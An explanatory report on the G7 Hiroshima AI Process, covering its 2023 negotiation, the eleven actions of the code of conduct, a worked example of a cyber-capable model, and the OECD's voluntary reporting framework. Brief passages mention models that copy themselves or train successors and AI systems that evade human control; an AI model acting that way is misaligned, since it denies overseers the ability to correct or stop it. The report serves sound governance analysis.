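# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process: what a voluntary club of rich democracies did about advanced AI

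## The G7 and the making of the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. It covers advanced artificial intelligence and deals mainly with generative AI, which can produce text, images or computer code on request. By December the leaders had endorsed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. The code is voluntary, and no G7 body can fine or stop a company that ignores it. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, on how they apply the code.

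### How the G7 works

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. The club began in 1975, when the leaders of the main Western market democracies met at Rambouillet in France. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, two of its founders, the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, disliked the formality of large international organisations and wanted something looser.

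The Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7* describes the G7 as a grouping with no treaty or permanent secretariat, whose members decide by consensus. A single member can therefore keep a sentence out of a statement, and the statements create no legal duties. Germany's health ministry argues in *The Group of Seven* that the statements still matter because the members' combined political and economic weight leads many other countries and international organisations to look to them.

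The G7 presidency passes from one member country to the next every January, and the EU does not take a turn. The country holding the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and chooses which ministers will meet. A topic it cares about can advance quickly and then lose attention just as quickly when the presidency changes.

The G7 relies on the OECD for research and drafting. The OECD grew out of Europe's response to the Marshall Plan and spends much of its time comparing the policies of its members, which include all seven G7 countries. By its own account, it supplies evidence, data and expertise at the invitation of each presidency, and its secretary-general attends the leaders' summit. It also contributed to the G7's 1989 decision to set up the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. On AI, the OECD could offer a text that every G7 government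 had already accepted, which was more useful than staff.

### The OECD AI Principles of 2019

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries and six others (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) adopted what the OECD (2019) called the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. An expert group of more than 50 people had guided the drafting. According to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the group included representatives of 20 governments and people from business, labour, civil society and universities. Two of the centre's directors were in the group.

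The OECD text sets out five principles for AI systems and the people who run them. AI should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; produce results that people can understand and challenge; and stay robust and safe throughout its life. Those who build and operate it should be accountable for how it works. The principles are not legally binding, but OECD texts of this sort often influence later laws. Project DISCO's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence* points out that the organisation's 1980 privacy guidelines underlie many later privacy laws. In June 2019 ministers of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Russia, issued AI principles that drew heavily on the OECD's five.

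The United States supported the 2019 text partly because the chairman steered the debates towards a framework the country could accept, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. This account rests on one anonymous interview with a government representative to the OECD, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what happened in 2023.

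### Minilateral cooperation and its price

Political scientists call cooperation among a few chosen states "minilateral", in contrast to multilateral cooperation, which is open to all. Miles Kahler coined the noun "minilateralism" in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it with *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*. Naím complained that large groups of countries had agreed on almost nothing of substance since the mid-1990s. He proposed inviting the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem. This "magic number" varies by problem. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. Naím expected the countries left out to call the method undemocratic, and replied that a deal among a few could serve as a foundation, open to any country willing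 to follow its rules.

Within a week, Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on an international law blog, objected that the debate had almost entirely ignored legality and the force of norms. Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a fuller criticism in *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015). He grants that small informal groups are fast and flexible, but sees little concrete evidence that they achieve more than formal bodies. Climate is a difficult example for Naím, because governments did set up a forum of the 17 largest emitters, close to the group he had recommended. Patrick judged its achievements negligible, since it mostly released summaries of its own conversations.

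Patrick also worries that small clubs may produce goods for their members instead of for everyone, and that poorer countries have no say in decisions that affect them. Patrick does not think clubs can escape the tension between effectiveness, which calls for a small group, and legitimacy, which calls for a broad one. The Financial Action Task Force shows how a club can still spread its rules. It grew to 36 members, and its standards became part of the International Monetary Fund's work and of UN Security Council resolutions. It could also put pressure on jurisdictions that did not cooperate by publicly naming them.

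The G7 is not a magic-number group for AI, since its membership is a product of history and excludes China, which has a large AI industry. Patrick describes its members as having broadly shared values, strategic interests and policy preferences. Such a group can agree on wording faster than a mixed one, but the wording covers fewer of the governments and companies that matter. Natorski would resist calling the Hiroshima AI Process minilateral in the closed sense, since other countries can declare their support for it, and from May 2024 many did so through a Friends Group. That is fair for the later years, but in 2023 the seven and the EU negotiated the text among themselves, with support from the OECD, and everyone else could only be consulted or asked to sign up.

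### Why Japan took it up

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. According to Natorski, the G7's work on AI started at a ministerial meeting under Japan's previous presidency, in 2016, and continued under Italy and Canada. In 2020 Canada and France led the founding of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate group for practical projects, which the G7 would also draw on.

By the spring of 2023 generative AI had reached the general public, and governments felt they were late to respond. Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) reported that the EU had moved closer in May to passing what might be the world's first comprehensive AI law. In the week of the summit, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, urged the US Congress to impose new rules, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

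Prime Minister Kishida Fumio also wanted to advance an older Japanese project, "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely so long as privacy and security are protected. The G7's digital ministers had given it a prominent place in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) of 30 April. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), Kishida linked the project to AI at the leaders' working lunch on 19 May. He gave trustworthy, human-centred AI as one reason to set up an international arrangement for data flows soon, and said Japan would help to pay for it.

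Japan probably had a commercial motive too. It had no general AI statute and relied on guidelines from its ministries, so it had much to gain from what diplomats call "interoperability", meaning national rules compatible enough for a company to satisfy several at once.

### Where the members disagreed

Interoperability was a problem because the members were taking different approaches to regulation. In 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, a binding law that puts most of its duties on high-risk uses and bans some uses. Canada's government had followed in 2022 with a bill that, like the AI Act, covered all industries. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, by contrast, as leaning towards rules for particular industries or for only the most powerful general-purpose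 models. The main federal document in the United States at the time was a voluntary risk management framework from January 2023.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, both at Japanese universities, think the gap is narrower than it looks. They argue that all these governments concentrate on high-risk AI and that the code of conduct closely matches the principles in each country's rules. Their argument is persuasive about principles, but it doesn't settle the governments' disagreement over whether a regulator should be able to punish a company for falling short.

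A common binding rule was therefore not an option. The EU could hardly give up a law that was halfway through its legislature, and, as Patrick had noted years earlier, the US Senate almost never consents to multilateral treaties.

### From the summit to the framework

In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders supported a common goal of trustworthy AI but accepted that the "approaches and policy instruments" used to reach it "may vary across G7 members". They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The mandate covered only "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" on subjects such as copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation, and did not mention a code of conduct.

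Over the summer the OECD surveyed G7 members on their priorities and turned the answers into a report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which helped structure the talks. Members' main worries included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and safety. They hoped for higher productivity, better health care and help with climate change.

On 7 September the digital ministers met online, welcomed the report and went well beyond the May mandate. In their *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* (2023) they committed to guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and listed ten draft principles. They also spelled out the May compromise by stating that jurisdictions could apply the principles in their own way, through "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a mixture.

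Seven weeks later there were eleven principles. The new one covered personal data and intellectual property, which in September the ministers had left for further discussion. Negotiators had also changed the other ten, strengthening some and weakening others. The first principle in the draft covered safety measures before a system's release, while the final version covers risks throughout the system's life. But the principle on marking AI-generated content gained the words "where technically feasible", and where developers had been asked to align with recognised technical standards, they were now asked to adopt international ones "where appropriate".

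On 30 October the leaders published the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), which welcomed the eleven principles and the code and called on developers to commit to the code. The leaders said they looked forward to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days later. They also told their ministers to finish a wider package by the end of the year and to consult people beyond the G7, including in developing countries.

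Junji Suzuki, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the online meeting that completed the package on 1 December, as Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) reported. The ministers called it the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, and in their statement of that day (2023) they named its four parts:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
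- the guiding principles, now in two versions: the October text for developers of advanced AI, and a new one that extends the eleven principles to all "AI actors", users included, and adds a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy
- the code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems
- cooperation on projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, for example on countering disinformation

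The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December 2023 in a general statement that dealt mostly with Ukraine, the Middle East and the economy. The ministers had written that the result showed "democracies can act quickly", but the leaders' statement replaced "democracies" with "we".

### Why it went so fast

The G7 published the code 164 days after the lunch in Hiroshima. It could move that quickly largely because the code lists actions for companies, while governments undertook only to encourage and promote them. No government promised to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Under the December framework, the principles could inform policy while members worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. A European official could therefore take the code as a stopgap until the AI Act arrived, while an American or Japanese official could take it as close to sufficient.

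A rough comparison with other negotiations helps to show how much the G7's small membership mattered. The G7 seems to have reached agreement mainly because its text was voluntary, while shared values made it possible to agree on eleven fairly specific actions rather than a general statement of concern. At the UK's summit in early November 2023, 28 participants including China and India supported a joint declaration, so a broad group can also agree quickly on a text that requires little, but that declaration contained no code for developers. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI was also voluntary, yet Natorski describes Russia and Iran trying to obstruct it throughout the negotiations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, was meanwhile drafting a binding convention on AI, with the United States, Canada and Japan as observers. At American request, the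 states held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors, and the convention was not ready until 2024.

The same wording postponed the hardest question, which was how to make sure developers followed the code. Patrick doubted whether informal commitments are credible without enforcement, and pointed to the G20, whose members review each other's economic plans but had been unwilling to call out those that fell short. The G7's ministers knew of the gap, and in their December work plan they promised a proposal for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to hold developers to the code. They repeated the commitment in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), and the OECD opened the resulting questionnaire to companies in February 2025, fifteen months after the code was published.

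## What the guiding principles and the code of conduct ask of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on which the OECD's questionnaire is based, is eight pages long. It has a preamble and eleven actions, each with a few paragraphs of explanation. The governments called it a "living document" and promised to update it as necessary, but it seems not to have changed since they published it on 30 October 2023. A timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, runs to March 2026 and lists no revised version.

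### Who the code covers and how firm it is

The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and the most advanced foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). The G7 did not explain how to tell whether a system qualifies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the governments probably kept the definition loose so that it could keep up with the technology. They add that nobody has settled which criteria should count, such as the computing used in training, the size and quality of the data set, or the kinds of input and output a system handles. In practice each developer decides whether the code applies to it. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies can all endorse the code.

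The word "must" appears once in the code, where it requires states to respect international human rights law. For developers the usual verb is "should". In softer passages the G7 only encourages organisations to do something, or to consider doing it. In a few places organisations "commit" to an action, which sounds stronger, but a company that has not endorsed the code has made no commitment. The word "appropriate" appears more than thirty times, often to let developers judge when or how far a recommendation applies. Under a general condition, developers should follow all eleven actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks".

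The preamble contains the closest thing to a prohibition. In it, the G7 says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that weaken democracy, badly hurt particular people or groups, help terrorists, encourage crime or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls such conduct "not acceptable". The G7 does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial, or who decides.

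### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Action 1 is the longest and matters most for safety. It asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should combine their own testing with independent outside testing and use several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. Developers should reduce the risks they find so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks".

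Developers should also "seek to enable traceability" for data sets, processes and decisions. That means keeping records that let someone work out later what went into the system and why, and keeping the supporting technical documentation up to date. Without such records, a tester who finds a dangerous behaviour has little chance of finding its cause.

The code then lists seven kinds of risk that developers should bear in mind when they design their tests:

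- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example a system that makes it easier for people outside governments to develop or use one
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- risks to health and safety, including those that arise when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
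- risks to society and individuals, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

The G7 does not rank these dangers, although they differ greatly in scale and in how easy they are to test for. Developers "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate", which requires them to examine the dangers but not to reach any particular level of safety. Some items are also too broad to guide a test. For instance, developers routinely use one model's output to train another, and the G7 did not distinguish this from the alarming case of a model that builds successors on its own initiative.

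### The other ten actions

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and take "appropriate action" against them. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents. It asks them only to consider making it easier for users and others to report problems, for example by paying bounties to those who find weaknesses, so a developer that considers a bounty scheme and rejects it is still following the code.

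Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases". The report should give details of their evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights, and the results of any red-teaming that tested whether the model was ready to leave development. It should also cover the model's capabilities, the limits that affect how people should use it, and its effects on matters such as bias and privacy. This is one of the firmer actions, but its weak point is the word "significant", since a developer could present a large change as a minor update.

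Under the heading of Action 4, organisations need only "work towards" sharing information among developers, governments, civil society and academia. This information includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. Developers should share it with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The heading also covers incident reporting, which was missing from the draft list in the G7 ministers' September statement (2023).

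Under Action 5, the G7 expects developers to set up and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks, update them regularly and train staff in them. The policies should cover the whole life of a system "where feasible". The action does not specify who in a company has the final say over a release.

Action 6, the most concrete of the eleven, covers security. Much of it concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision, so developers should keep them in a secure environment that few people can reach. They should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities and a programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. A reviewer can check that comparison because a company already knows how it guards its trade secrets.

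Under Action 7, developers should, "where technically feasible", build reliable methods such as watermarking to help people recognise AI-generated content. The data attached to the content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user. Developers should also "endeavor" to provide tools that let people check whether something came from the developer's system. The G7 encourages developers to use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

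In action 8, organisations commit to research on safety, security and trustworthiness and to developing tools that reduce risks. The topics range from protecting children to the environmental impact of AI. The action sets no minimum budget, so a company that spends very little on safety research could claim to honour it. Action 9 asks organisations to develop advanced AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges", notably climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy. It would be hard to show that a company had breached action 9.

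In action 10 the G7 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The subjects include testing methods, watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting. This may matter more than the mild wording suggests, because a technical standard can contain the measurements and procedures that the code lacks.

Action 11, on data, has some of the weakest wording in the code. The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Suitable measures "could include" training techniques that preserve privacy, or tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential data. The only firm sentence is that organisations should comply with applicable law, which they already have to do.

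### How the three texts differ

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has almost the same eleven headings as the code, in five pages instead of eight. It leaves out most of what a safety team could use, including a list of dangers, a list of contents for a transparency report and advice on storing model weights.

In two places, though, the principles are stronger than the longer code. Under the principles, organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". In the code, transparency is only one of several measures developers could take to protect data. The principles also condemn systems that "enable criminal misuse", whereas the code has "promote criminal misuse". A company can enable a crime without promoting it, so the code's clause is narrower. It is unclear whether the drafters intended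 this. Both texts include the clause about substantial risks to security.

The third text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* from December 2023, is for everyone else. It repeats the eleven headings without the explanations and applies them only "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 accepted that only developers can carry out some of them. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot cannot secure the chatbot's weights.

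Under the twelfth principle, on responsible use, AI actors should look for opportunities to improve their own digital literacy and awareness, and where appropriate other people's, including on how advanced AI can worsen risks such as the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities. The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 adds that efforts should match both the risk of the system and the role of the person or organisation, and that users of open-source AI are not exempt. The G7 wrote no matching code of conduct, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model has twelve principles but no list of detailed actions.

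### A worked example: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. In the last round of red-teaming, its testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working programs to exploit them. An amateur using it can break into systems that only an expert could break into before. The company has endorsed the code and wants to follow it.

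Under action 1, the company was right to test for offensive cyber capability, which is on the list of dangers, and it should now document the finding, evaluate it further, bring in independent testers and reduce the risk. But the same item on the list includes a reminder that such capabilities have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, offer it only to vetted security teams, or release it widely with some filters. The code contains no capability threshold (a test result above which the developer has to act) and no instruction to compare the model with what attackers can already do. Two companies with identical results could make opposite decisions and both claim to follow action 1.

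The code also imposes no duty to stop, and it has no provisions on pausing training or withdrawing a model already on sale. The closest wording is the preamble's clause against deploying systems in ways that pose substantial risks to security. A company that decides its model poses such a risk should not release it in that way, but the decision belongs to the company, which has a commercial interest in going ahead.

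The code's voluntary status does not explain this gap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, asks developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate and to make explicit "go/no-go" decisions before major stages of development or deployment. It quotes the American risk management framework of January 2023, under which "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" when risks become unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. The United States had therefore published plainer advice on stopping, also without legal force, nine months before it agreed to the code.

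If the company releases the model, then under action 2 it should monitor for criminal use and respond, for example by closing attackers' accounts. The code's passages on vulnerabilities seem to cover weaknesses in AI systems but not the flaws that the model has found in other people's software, although telling the makers of that software about them is probably the most urgent thing the company can do.

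Under action 3, the company should publish its cyber evaluations and red-teaming results in a transparency report. The code has no guidance on which details to leave out because they would help attackers. It also sets no deadline for publishing. If the company keeps the model for its own engineers, there may be no release to report on, even though staff could misuse the model or outsiders could steal it.

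Action 4 comes closest to a duty to tell a government. It asks developers to share information with others, including public authorities, on matters that include "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", but the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to do so. The G7 named no office to contact and set no deadline, so a company could inform its national cybersecurity agency before release, a year afterwards or not at all.

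Action 5 helps if the company has prepared. A good risk policy would already contain a threshold for cyber capability and name the person who decides, but the code requires neither. Under action 6, the company should guard the weights more closely than before because they are now more attractive to thieves. The code warns against "unsanctioned release" but does not address a release the company itself approves. The company could publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It would then have little chance of monitoring misuse or correcting its decision.

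The later actions matter less here. Watermarks would not stop attack code from working. The company could invest in defensive research under action 8 and help to write a standard for cyber testing under action 10. Action 11 tells organisations to comply with the law, so it would cover any national law that requires a report to the authorities. The code would impose no penalty if the company ignored all of this advice, and it has no procedure for a victim or a rival to complain.

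### How the transparency provisions compared with other texts

An early attempt to measure the code looked only at public disclosure. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, compared six government texts with a list of 100 transparency indicators. The indicators come from an index that scored ten major developers in 2023 and gave them an average of 37 out of 100. They cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing, then the model itself, and finally its use. The researchers went through the transparency requirements in each text and counted the indicators that matched. These were the results as of February 2024, when EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act but it had not yet become law:

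| Text | Resources | Model | Use | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding, agreed) | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (binding, proposed) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code (voluntary) | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct (voluntary) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order (binding) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

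The G7 code ranked third overall and first among the voluntary texts. It scored zero for resources, so a developer could follow the code without publishing anything about its training data, data workers or computing. That fits with the weaker wording on training data in action 11. Fifty-seven of the indicators matched none of the six texts.

Bommasani and colleagues complained that the transparency requirements in all six "lack specificity". Governments had not specified how precisely developers should report numbers or how they should present evaluations, and had not allowed for differences between types of model, such as text and image models. The requirements were also often superficial. For example, a developer might only have to describe a model's risks, while the index also covers whether the developer demonstrates and evaluates them.

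The researchers chose the standard themselves, so a low score partly reflects how much detail they wanted. Their measure covers public disclosure, so it gives little weight to security for model weights, where the G7 code is strongest. Still, the comparison supports their complaint. The White House commitments of July 2023 list almost the same contents for a transparency report as action 3, though the G7 added risks to human rights. But the White House text also lets companies withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The company with the cyber-capable model would need such a rule, and action 3 contains only a general "as appropriate".

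### The dispute over vague wording

The governments had reasons for writing loosely. In their September statement, the ministers wanted "appropriate guardrails, based on risks", and an approach that could adapt as the technology and its dangers changed. A numerical threshold set in October 2023 would have reflected the models of that autumn. The American executive order, signed the day the G7 published its code, applied some of its duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A regulator can check such a figure fairly easily, but it measures the size of a training run, and a model trained with less computation may be just as good at hacking.

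National differences gave the drafters another reason. Yoichi Iida, a former assistant vice-minister in the Japanese government, chaired *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. He recalled that the G7 had discussed how jurisdictions differ in their social, cultural and historical conditions, so their approaches to AI have to differ too. Japan also prefers voluntary rules at home. In its guidelines for business, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications argues that detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations" and that goals without legal force will encourage voluntary effort. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, says people have sometimes mistaken this approach for "hands-off" regulation.

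Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a report on a workshop held at Google, thought the code stood out from many sets of AI principles because it was relatively specific about who is responsible and what they should do. They suggested that this was helping companies to take it up quickly, but the one supportive sentence they quoted, from a November 2023 statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is thin evidence for that. At the IGF session, Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY said the code had helped organisations by giving more detail than the OECD principles on questions such as what good transparency involves.

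Habuka and Socol de la Osa are sympathetic to the process but still conclude that the code's lack of specificity "currently limits its practical utility". The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they compare the code with different things. The code is much more detailed than the OECD's five principles of 2019, but much less detailed than a rule an inspector could use to find a company at fault.

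The case for flexibility is persuasive for capability thresholds. A ban on models that can find software flaws would take a useful tool away from the people who fix those flaws, and any fixed test score might be out of date within months. The case is less persuasive for procedure, because a deadline for publishing a transparency report, or a requirement to tell a named authority about a dangerous capability, would not go out of date as models improved. The governments probably left out such requirements because some of them did not want those obligations, and because a stricter voluntary text might have attracted fewer companies.

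The additions that Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose for a second version include a glossary, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, common audit procedures, and some means of redress for people whom AI systems harm. They would also categorize systems by their potential for harm, perhaps borrowing from the AI Act. CAIDP went further in June 2025. It welcomed the first company reports but urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, with clear prohibitions and a "termination obligation" for AI systems that evade human control. The G7 has instead put its effort into the reporting framework, with questions that follow the code's actions and a second version of the framework in May 2026.

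## How the OECD reporting framework works

The reporting framework is a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers. It began with *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, an annex to the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, in which G7 ministers undertook to introduce "tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations apply the code. They wanted to make developers more accountable and to learn whether the code was having any effect. The monitoring would cover only organisations that volunteered. G7 leaders backed the plan in their Apulia communiqué, and the OECD drafted the questions with outside help.

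### Who helped to write the questions

Seventeen organisations joined the task force that advised on the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three were the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French national testing laboratory LNE and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

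The companies that the G7 wanted to monitor therefore helped decide what it would ask them. They could tell the OECD which questions a developer can answer without giving away secrets, but they also had an interest in keeping the questions easy. It is unclear how much any of them shaped particular questions.

### The pilot of 2024

The OECD tested a draft, titled *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), from 19 July to 6 September 2024. It had 53 numbered questions in the order of the code's eleven actions, with the text of each action printed above its questions. Some questions were open, and others had yes/no answers or tick boxes. Respondents had to submit everything in a single session.

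Twenty organisations from ten countries took part. They included start-ups, large technology companies, universities, research institutes and consultancies that audit AI. Five of the countries belong to the G7 (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. Nobody took part from France, or from Italy, which held the presidency. The G7 kept the answers confidential to encourage frankness, so outsiders have only the summary in the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Respondents liked the draft's broad coverage and its close match with the code. Their requests for changes were more specific:

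- 14 organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions
- 13 wanted more freedom in formatting, such as bullet points and links
- 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples
- 9 wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents"
- 6 wanted a closer fit with other voluntary schemes, such as the White House commitments
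- 6 wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about exposing confidential information

In October 2024 the Italian presidency set out its next steps in the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD would compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten the text, build an online form and propose a brand for participants. G7 members agreed on the questionnaire and the basic rules at the end of the year.

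### What the pilot changed

The OECD shortened the questionnaire, which was what respondents wanted most. It replaced the eleven groups of questions with seven themes and cut the number of questions from 53 to 39. Part of the reduction comes only from merging old questions. Question 1e, for example, covers risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose problems.

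The G7 did less about the other requests. Version 1 has no glossary and still uses "unreasonable risks" without explaining the term. Some organisations had wanted a choice of disclosure levels, including one that would show the public only combined results, but the G7 decided that the OECD would publish every answer in full. This was probably the most important decision of the exercise, because without it outsiders would have had nothing to examine.

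Shortening the questionnaire also removed useful detail. The draft listed the dangers named under action 1 of the code, and organisations had to explain how they identified them. Version 1 does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks on others or models that copy themselves, so a developer can complete it without writing about any of these. The OECD also dropped a question about when in a system's life the developer runs evaluations, although the code recommends testing at several points.

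The OECD added the sources of training data and annotation work, which the draft had left out and question 3d now covers. Bommasani and colleagues had given the code zero for disclosure about the resources that go into a model, so on this point companies face a more demanding question than the code would suggest.

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Its *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) lists 13 companies that had promised to complete the framework. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). None was European or Canadian. The OECD invited the first reports by 15 April 2025 and has accepted others at any time since.

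### Submitting a report

An organisation can report if it is based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions, according to the OECD's rules:

- it is a member of the OECD
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the 2019 text that contains the five AI principles

These conditions exclude developers based in China. They do not require an applicant to be large or important, and the OECD's secretariat does not check whether an applicant develops advanced AI. One of the organizations that have reported is a South Korean preparatory school.

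To start a report, the person submitting it creates an account with their name, job title and work email address, which the OECD uses to authenticate the responses. Several departments may need to contribute, so organisations can download the questions as a Word file to share, but they have to submit the answers online. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* puts the time needed at three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can collect the information. Organisations have to answer every question but should leave out confidential or proprietary data.

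Companies also have to attest to their answers, which in version 1 means ticking a box at the end of the form to confirm that the information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission to the best of your knowledge". This wording protects a company that makes an honest mistake or later changes its practices. The form does not require a signature from the chief executive or a board member, so the person attesting may have little power over how the company develops its models.

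The OECD then publishes the whole report on its website under the organisation's name. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD adds the organisation's name, logo and report to a list of participants under the Hiroshima AI Process brand.

The OECD says in a disclaimer that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the brand in more positive terms, referring to a global commitment to "transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". A customer who sees the emblem without the disclaimer could easily mistake it for a safety mark.

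Organisations must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may request extra submissions in between. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it said organisations were "invited" to update their reports annually, although the rules on its website still required this.

### What the secretariat checks

Before listing an organisation, the OECD's secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials are accessible. Under the rules, the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions." The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but the rules do not require it to do so or to compare that information with the report.

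The secretariat can therefore confirm that a company has described a security programme, but not that the programme exists. This is a modest result, given that the OECD (2024) announced the pilot as a first step towards a "robust monitoring mechanism". Checking companies' claims would have required access to their records, staff with the expertise to judge them, and money. A stricter scheme would probably also have attracted fewer volunteers.

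The OECD may remove an organisation from the list on any of four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year
- it fails to respond in time to a request for an extra submission
- it has acted in a way that conflicts with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge

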